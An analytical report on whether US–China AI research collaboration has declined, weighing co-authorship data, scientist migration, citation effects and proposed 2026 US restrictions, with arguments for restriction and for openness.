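ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, updated in December 2025, covers AI research by country. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) used ETO data to report more than 46,000 US–China AI papers over the previous decade. A ten-year total can't show whether the annual number is rising or falling. The average is about 4,600 papers a year, less than half of the AI Index's count for 2021, so ETO must have used a narrower definition of AI or of a joint paper.

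Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports a more recent count by WIRED, which covers one leading machine learning conference. WIRED used Codex, an AI tool from OpenAI, to find papers on which American and Chinese laboratories had worked together.

| NeurIPS | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 4,497 | 5,290 |
| US–China papers | 134 | 141 |
| Share | 3.0% | 2.7% |

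From 2024 to 2025, the number of joint US–China papers at the conference rose slightly, but their share fell slightly. At the 2024 rate, the 2025 conference would have had about 158 joint papers, 17 more than it had. A difference this size would arise by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

A 3% share isn't unusually low. The AI Index's figures imply that US–China papers made up about 2% of the world's AI publications in 2021, when the two countries were by far the most frequent partners. The NeurIPS share is also too recent to show whether the conference had more US–China papers before 2019.

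Some contact between the two research communities doesn't involve co-authorship. WIRED also found that Llama, an AI model from the American company Meta, featured in 106 Chinese papers.

The strongest evidence of a continuing decline comes from ASPI, whose data on 74 critical technologies extend to 2024. US–China collaboration peaked in 2019 and has since fallen, even without adjusting for growth in research. The share of China's international collaborations that involve US scientists has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now.

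ASPI adds that, adjusted for output, collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. The number of joint papers could still be higher than in 2005, because the measure, like Salton's cosine, divides joint work by the geometric mean of the two countries' output. World output in the data grew fivefold between 2005 and 2024, and China's share rose from 13% to nearly 40%, so Chinese output grew about 15-fold. If American output only doubled, matching the 2005 level would require more than five times as much joint work as in 2005.

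The fall since 2019 is harder to dismiss, but it may look larger than it is because ASPI gives less weight to US–China papers that also have authors in other countries. According to Chemistry World's *US influence on international research partnerships in decline*, Clarivate analysts found that researchers in general are moving from two-country partnerships to larger international projects. ASPI's measure could therefore fall even if the number of papers with American and Chinese authors stayed the same.

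The same analysis found that the United States "appears in decline as a research partner" more generally, as scientists elsewhere form partnerships with each other more quickly. This wider change could explain part of the fall in the American share of China's collaborations. ASPI doesn't report AI separately in these totals, and AI was an exception to the overall fall in 2021.

Zhang and colleagues describe a "strategic bifurcation" in AI since 2022, which fits ASPI's results. But the phrase refers to the shape of the whole network and doesn't establish that the annual number of US–China papers fell.

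### The pandemic, missing records and dual affiliations

The pandemic closed borders and stopped most scientific travel in 2020, soon after US–China affinity began to fall. Kitajima and Okamura argue that the pandemic can't be the only cause, because it affected every country and no other pair they studied moved apart. China kept its border controls longer than most countries, so the pandemic could have harmed its partnerships more than those of other countries. But longer controls should also have weakened China's ties with Japan and Europe.

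The pandemic explanation also doesn't fit the timing well. Many papers published in 2020 reported work that began before the pandemic, particularly in fields with slow journals. The pandemic more plausibly explains slow growth in 2021, and in AI, where researchers often publish within months. But if it were the main cause, collaboration should have recovered after travel resumed, and ASPI's data show no such recovery by 2024.

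Records added late to the database misled readers of the 2022 AI Index, but they affect affinity less. Okamura downloaded his data in late 2022, about ten months after the end of the last year he analysed. Affinity is also a ratio, so a delay that affects joint and domestic papers equally cancels out.

Missing addresses don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose the database records each country's address on 80% of its papers, and the gaps on joint papers are independent. It would identify 80% of each country's papers but only 64% of the joint ones, which would lower measured affinity by about a fifth. The share of OpenAlex works with a known country rose until 2022, which should have raised measured affinity and so probably hid part of the fall that Okamura found. Coverage worsened after 2022, which could exaggerate any fall since then.

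A drop in dual affiliations is a more serious alternative explanation, because one researcher with addresses in both countries is enough to make a paper count as US–China. Kitajima and Okamura cite Van Noorden's (2022) analysis of Scopus, which found that the number of such researchers fell by more than 20% after 2019.

The effect on joint papers depends on how many count as joint only because an author has affiliations in both countries. If a quarter do, and those papers fall in proportion to the number of dual-affiliated researchers, a 20% drop in those researchers would remove 5% of joint papers, which is as large as the fall across all fields in 2021. The loss would clearly reflect less scientific contact only if the researchers had given up real jobs rather than honorary titles.

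Dual affiliations also complicate Kitajima and Okamura's second test, which follows up to 199 of the most productive researchers in each discipline and year. If a researcher lists addresses in both countries two years in a row, the method counts a flow of knowledge in each direction. If the researcher keeps only the Chinese address in the second year, it counts only a flow from the United States to China.

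Kitajima and Okamura studied knowledge flows among five parties. Between 2001 and 2018, the flow from China to the United States and the flow from the United States to China each rose from below 20% to above 30% of the total. China's flow to the United States then fell in many natural sciences, while the flow in the other direction rose, fell and rose again. They conclude that China was redirecting its knowledge away from the United States.

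A similar pattern would appear if researchers in China stopped listing a second, American address. The flow to the United States would fall at once, but the flow to China would continue for another year. The test is therefore not independent evidence that people stopped working together. It also relies on the most productive author profiles, which are the most likely to combine several people with the same name.

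### Which claims hold

For AI, the evidence supports the view that growth in joint papers had slowed by 2021 and that affinity has probably fallen, but not that the number of joint papers has fallen. The evidence of a decline is considerably stronger for science as a whole and for critical technologies. The table gives the result for each meaning of decoupling.

| Claim | Source | Coverage | Does it hold? |
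|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer joint papers | Stanford HAI | AI, 2020–21 | No, up 2.1% |
| Fewer joint papers | ETO | AI, 2020–21 | No, up about 3% |
| Fewer joint papers | Knight | NeurIPS, 2024–25 | No, up from 134 to 141 |
| Fewer joint papers | Japanese analysis cited by ETO | All fields, 2020–21 | Yes, down 5% |
| Fewer joint papers | ASPI | 74 critical technologies, 2019–24 | Yes, on a weighted count |
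| Smaller share of papers | Knight | NeurIPS, 2024–25 | Unclear, 3.0% to 2.7% |
| Smaller share of China's international work | ASPI | 74 critical technologies, 2016–24 | Yes, nearly half to just over a quarter |
| Lower affinity | Okamura | 15 disciplines, 2019–21 | Yes in most; probably in AI |
| Lower affinity | Kitajima and Okamura | Natural sciences, from 2019 | Yes |
| Larger shortfall against chance | Gallo and colleagues | AI, 2000–21 | Yes, but growth may explain it |
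| Weaker preference after adjustment for size | *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* | All fields, since 2015 | Yes |

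## Why US–China ties form, and what policy does to them

Research partnerships often begin between people who already know each other. In AI, many of the people who link the United States and China have worked in both countries, so visa and employment policies can change the number of joint papers even if they don't cover joint research.

### Scientists who move

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) covers 362,929 AI scientists and 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It counts someone as an AI scientist if they had written at least three papers, most of them on AI. It counts a scientist as having moved if they published from one country and later began publishing from another. It excludes anyone who listed addresses in both countries at the same time.

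The United States and China were each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. Many of those who moved from the United States to China were probably going home. If a Chinese student publishes a first paper during a doctorate in California and then takes a job in Shanghai, only the move to Shanghai is counted, because the move to California came before any publications. A program that infers ancestry from names classified 96.0% of those moving to China and 98.8% of those moving to the United States as Asian. Because that category includes non-Chinese names, the figures only roughly indicate how many movers belonged to the Chinese diaspora.

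Both groups kept working with colleagues in the country they had left. AlShebli and colleagues compared each group with scientists in its new country who had not made the same move. They matched scientists on length of career, papers published in the year of the move and citations received by then, using coarsened exact matching, which compares only people who fall in the same band on each measure.

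| Move | Movers' papers with co-authors in the country they left | Matched scientists' papers with co-authors in that country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to China | 54.45% | 2.78% | 20 |
| China to United States | 42.21% | 1.46% | 29 |

Gaps this large are unlikely to come only from differences in field or ability. But the matching can't show that moving caused the joint papers. Some scientists move because they already have partners in the other country, and they might have kept writing with those partners from home. A better test would compare movers with scientists who had the same kind of foreign co-authors but stayed. Also, some papers published soon after a move report work the team finished before it.

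Microsoft's Beijing laboratory may have inflated the first row, because the study used the same database as Tang and colleagues. If the study also placed the laboratory in the United States, a researcher who left it for Tsinghua University would count as a migrant, and that researcher's later papers with former colleagues would count as papers with Americans.

Among scientists who move to China, the share of papers with American co-authors falls from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later. Among those who move to the United States, the share with Chinese co-authors rises from 45% to 51% over the same period, perhaps because China's fast-growing research community gave them more potential partners. The ten-year figures cover only people who moved by about 2011, and later movers may behave differently.

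Even a small number of movers could produce much of the collaboration. If 5% of China's AI scientists had moved from the United States and published as much as everyone else, they would account for about half of Chinese scientists' work with American co-authors, at the rates in the table.

An outflow of US-trained Chinese scientists should at first increase the number of US–China ties in co-authorship data. If a scientist leaves Boston for Beijing and keeps writing with a colleague in Boston, their new papers count as US–China papers instead of domestic ones. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) gives a common but different account, in which a large outflow of these scientists after 2018 severed many ties between the countries.

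Much of the effect on joint papers may still be to come, as existing partnerships fade and fewer young researchers arrive to start new ones. Chen reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell 29%, from 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25. The number of Americans studying in China fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000.

### Whether joint papers are better

AlShebli and colleagues also tested whether joint US–China papers receive more citations. They assigned each paper to its last author's country and compared papers that had a co-author in the other country with papers that didn't. They matched the papers by publication year, team size and the last author's institution, and counted citations over the first two years.

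Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than matched papers throughout the period. For American-led papers, having Chinese co-authors made no difference to citations in the first decade but was associated with significantly more in the last five years. The claim in the study's abstract that the two countries "have always been more impactful when collaborating" is therefore true only of the Chinese-led papers.

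The main pattern also appeared in citations counted over five years and in comparisons of papers with the same last author. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, including databases and computer security.

Well-known professors may have more foreign partners, and comparing papers with the same last author helps account for this. It doesn't account for which projects a professor chooses to share. Suppose a professor's ambitious projects average 20 citations and routine ones average 5, and foreign co-authors add nothing to either. If 60% of the joint papers come from ambitious projects but only 30% of the others do, the joint papers will average 14 citations and the others 9.5, a 47% advantage that comes entirely from the choice of projects.

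A larger audience could explain another part of the difference, because a paper with authors in both countries may attract readers in both. AlShebli and colleagues checked for "home citations" by excluding citations from American papers to American-led work and from Chinese papers to Chinese-led work, and the broad pattern remained. But the extra readers of an American-led paper with a Chinese co-author are likely to be in China, and this check still counts their citations. Growth in Chinese AI research might then explain why the advantage for American-led papers appeared only recently. Counting only citations from third countries would be a better check.

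Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, whose reviewers don't see the authors' names. A larger audience can't easily explain the difference, but stronger teams could, since this comparison apparently did not match papers by team size or institution.

American-led papers also had a citation advantage when they had co-authors in Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada, though the advantage was largest with China. Chinese-led papers gained more from partners in five other countries, including India and South Korea, than from American partners. AlShebli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose than China from policies that discourage collaboration. Each country's loss would also depend on how many joint papers it gave up and what its researchers did instead, which per-paper averages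 don't measure.

The evidence suggests that joint papers attract more attention than similar papers from one country, but it doesn't show that adding a partner in the other country would improve a typical paper.

### The investigations of 2018

From 2018 to 2022, the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme to counter Chinese threats to national security that focused on technology and intellectual property. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, investigated hundreds of scientists, in most cases over resources they had received from China.

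These investigations allow a better test of what policy does, because they affected some scientists more than others. According to AlShebli and colleagues, a 2024 study by Jia and colleagues found that US–China collaboration in the life sciences declined markedly after the investigations. Scientists with past, current or planned projects in China told the researchers that they had become reluctant to start or continue collaborations. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that the affected scientists' research output fell significantly compared with that of their peers.

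The comparison with peers removes changes that affected everyone. If output fell from 10 papers to 9 in the affected group and rose from 10 to 10.5 among the peers, the estimated effect would be a loss of 1.5 papers. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same path. The pandemic may have violated this assumption by disrupting work with China more than work with other countries.

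The reluctance probably extends to AI, since the China Initiative focused on technology and scientists in any field could read about the prosecutions, but the effect may differ in size. An NIH investigation could threaten a biomedical laboratory's main source of income, whereas AI researchers depend less on the NIH and many work for companies. There seems to be no equivalent study of AI, but one could compare American AI researchers who had Chinese co-authors before 2018 with those whose foreign co-authors were in Britain or Germany.

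SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from a Stanford research centre, summarises survey research by Furnas, Jia, Roberts and Wang (2026). Among 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28% unconditionally supported a proposed collaboration with China, while 68% supported the same collaboration with Germany. In a survey of scientists, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. The gap appeared in all four fields tested (batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science), among Asian American scientists, and even among scientists who had worked with colleagues in China.

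Robotics is the closest of the four to AI, so a similar penalty in AI would be unsurprising. But scientists' survey answers may not match what they do when a particular colleague proposes a paper. The penalty could reflect fear of investigation or concern about how China would use the results, which call for different policies.

### New rules in 2026

Two proposals would restrict federally funded work with China much more broadly than current law does. The first is the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party announced on 14 May in *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer-Funded Research from China* (2026). Its sponsors are John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, and Senator Jim Banks.

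The bill is not law. It was introduced in the House on 19 May and referred to the science committee, according to the official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026). The American Institute of Physics' page on the Senate version, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026), lists only its introduction on 14 May.

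The proposed SIRA Act covers institutions and people on US restricted lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, so it would not ban work with every Chinese university. It is narrower than the SAFE Act of 2025, which sought to bar collaboration with institutions in any country designated a foreign adversary. But *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Choate, warns that the bill's definition of collaboration includes routine activities. According to Science and Technology Daily, these include co-authoring papers, sharing data and jointly supervising students.

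Accounts differ on whether the bill would cover only federally funded work. Choate describes a ban on using federal research funds for these collaborations. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, writes that the bill would apply to researchers for as long as they hold a federal grant. On Zhang's account, a professor with one small federal grant couldn't write a paper with a listed university even if private money paid for all the work.

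The second proposal is the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), published on 29 May. It would stop recipients of federal awards from using the money for work with "covered" foreign countries or entities, including travel and overheads. Researchers could still collaborate using non-federal money, and an agency head could approve an exception for work that is in the national interest and poses no security risk.

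OMB presents the rule as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011. As Zhang points out, the two have little in common beyond restricting international work.

| | Wolf Amendment | OMB's proposed rule | SIRA bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money covered | Spending by NASA and the White House science office | Grants and similar awards from all agencies | Research funding |
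| Foreign partners covered | China and Chinese-owned companies | Countries regarded as adversaries or subject to security restrictions, and certain entities | Institutions and people on US restricted lists |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Congress has blocked it until 11 December | Introduced in May |

OMB wanted the rule to take effect by 1 October, but Congress blocked it in a law that temporarily funds the government. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, and that President Trump signed it on 2 September. The votes were for the whole funding package, so they don't measure support for the block. AIBS, a society of biologists, was still urging an extension on 18 November in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026).

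Unlike the Wolf Amendment, the rule would apply to projects with partners in several countries, so it could weaken ties with allies too. In a project with American, Chinese and British authors, the US–UK tie remains if the Chinese authors leave, but only the China–UK tie remains if the Americans leave. Zhang quotes the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, which expects Americans, rather than Chinese scientists, to leave large consortia because scientists elsewhere have little reason to exclude Chinese colleagues. The effect should be smaller in AI than in particle physics, since most AI papers come from one or two countries.

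The rule may discourage even the projects that its exceptions allow. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official at Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that universities would probably limit their foreign involvement and seek approval only when absolutely necessary. Researchers at companies that don't depend on federal grants would be largely unaffected, so the rule could shift the remaining US–China AI research towards industry.

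The Pentagon has already acted without a new law. It ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). The Select Committee on the CCP said in a press release on 19 October that the reviews had led to the end of more than 80 collaborations. That is about three per university if all of them were at those 30, though one agreement between institutions can produce many papers.

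### Chinese policy and the talks on AI

Chinese policy can also reduce joint papers. In 2020 China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued an evaluation policy that encourages researchers to publish in Chinese journals and gives less weight to international ones. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the policy hinders collaboration. It could also make collaboration harder to detect, because joint papers in Chinese-language journals are less likely to appear in databases such as Scopus. China also uses diplomacy to build scientific ties. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomatic engagement, argues that the United States must revitalise its scientific diplomacy to match China's. It warns that American influence would erode if China became the hub of global scientific collaboration.

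The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk more about AI. *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, an opinion article published on 2 November 2026 by the Chinese state-owned outlet Yicai Global, says that they recently held what was described as their first government-to-government dialogue on AI, and that they have made the talks a standing arrangement, with the first round expected as early as November. Officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the new part seems to be the standing arrangement.

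An opinion article is weak evidence of what the governments agreed. Even if its account is right, a dialogue between officials doesn't fund joint research or protect American professors who take part. Contact between officials could therefore increase while new rules reduce contact between scientists.

### The case for restriction

Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, published in November 2026, presents experts who disagree about whether the United States should be more or less open to China in science. Much of the wider disagreement is about what each side gains from joint research that it couldn't get from published papers.

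Supporters of restriction argue that China has used collaboration to acquire American technology. The Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) bases this argument on the committee's own investigations, federal enforcement actions and inspectors' findings. Some critics of tighter controls accept much of the premise. In *How Open Should American Science Be?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former director of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science writes that the Chinese government has pursued a comprehensive strategy to harvest American research and talent. But the former director warns that more top-down controls on basic science could be counterproductive, especially before anyone has analysed the effects of existing ones.

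A common reply is that university research is public anyway. In *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), the state-run newspaper China Daily quotes Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson as saying that theft is "a nonissue" for most of it. Stanford bans classified research on campus, and its scientists publish their results. But colleagues also share knowledge that never reaches a paper, such as which approaches failed. In AI, however, companies hold much of the most valuable unpublished knowledge, and rules about federal grants hardly affect them.

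The military argument is harder to answer. Moolenaar says that universities must not work with Chinese researchers on technology that could one day be used against the United States. In AI, it is difficult to draw that line by subject, since the same image-recognition method can help find a tumour or a target, but drawing it by institution is more workable. Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, two of the large producers of AI research with ties to China's defence industry, are on the Entity List.

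A ban on work with such institutions wouldn't stop them from reading published papers, but it would deny them direct help. The case for a ban is much weaker when it covers a whole country. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, has criticised even the SIRA bill as too broad, arguing that it could discourage legitimate, non-sensitive research and make it harder to out-innovate China.

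Others object that the relationship is unequal. In a discussion published by the National Academies, the China specialist Anna Puglisi argued that collaboration depends on transparency and reciprocity, and that China always works in its own interests. According to the summary of the discussion, Chinese universities, companies and courts also don't act as their American counterparts do. If American scientists share data and their partners can't, Americans gain less from the same number of joint papers. Co-authorship counts don't reflect this difference, because a paper counts the same whoever supplied the data. But unequal access is also a reason to negotiate better terms, since American scientists who withdraw lose the access they have.

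### The case for openness

Supporters of openness used to argue most often that joint research produces better science. As China has caught up, they have put more emphasis on access to Chinese work. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, by Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner, argues that blanket restrictions rest on an outdated belief in American superiority and would keep the United States from seeing Chinese research. Kivelson says that in his own field, Chinese researchers lead the world in many aspects of making and probing quantum materials, and that he needs to know the details of their experiments.

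Americans can read Chinese papers without co-writing them, so collaboration may add little access to Chinese research. Supporters of openness use the same argument to answer fears about technology transfer, so both sides must apply it consistently. The more collaboration passes on beyond the published paper, the greater both its risk and its benefit. When it passes on a great deal, the balance depends on which country is ahead in the subject. This favours deciding field by field over setting a single rule for all research with China.

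The sources on this side are also not independent of one another. Wagner co-wrote both the Quincy Institute's report and the Wagner and Cai network study, and Science and Technology Daily quotes both her and the report against the SIRA bill. Science and Technology Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, so it has an obvious interest in selecting American critics of American policy.

The argument from talent is more about recruiting researchers than about co-authoring papers. Science and Technology Daily cites a 2024 study by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers at leading US AI institutions were educated at Chinese universities and 37% at American ones. Another brief from the Quincy Institute argues that openness has historically given the United States a decisive advantage in attracting and using talent. A supporter of the new rules could reply that they restrict projects,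 not hiring, so American laboratories could still recruit Chinese researchers.

But the rules would affect those recruits most. By AlShebli and colleagues' figures, a rule that ended all work with co-authors in China would affect the research of an AI scientist who had moved from there about 29 times as much as that of a matched colleague. The actual losses would be smaller, because the OMB rule wouldn't cover privately funded papers and the SIRA bill would cover only partners on a list. This difference between the two scientists could still influence where a Chinese graduate chooses to work.

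The argument for cooperation that is most specific to AI concerns safety. The Yicai article proposes that the two countries exchange information after major AI incidents, warn each other about serious flaws in advanced models, and work towards common safety tests. For example, one government could mistake a cyberattack by an autonomous system for a hostile act by the other unless officials could check. Puglisi rejects the general claim that the United States needs China to deal with global problems, though she supports continued dialogue.

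Some kinds of safety work are riskier to share than others. Governments can agree on how to report accidents without revealing how they build their models, but jointly testing a model's ability to attack computer networks could teach both sides how to improve that ability. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest for incident reporting and weaker for research on dangerous abilities. Much of the work on incident reporting would never appear in a co-authorship network.

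Some US and Chinese proposals now resemble each other. The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* describes three tiers of research, with a middle "yellow" tier for unclassified fields that still need careful consideration. Yicai's article suggests strict limits on military AI and advanced chip design, and lists areas for cooperation. Chen describes a paper in which two Fudan University researchers also call for narrower collaboration within clearly defined boundaries.

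A tiered system would still leave open who decides which tier a project belongs in. The Quincy Institute wants specialists in each field to set the standards, while OMB's rule would let agency heads or officials they appoint decide on exceptions. The choice matters in AI because a small change in how research is applied can make harmless work sensitive. Specialists are more likely to notice such a change, but their colleagues, students or funding may depend on the decision.
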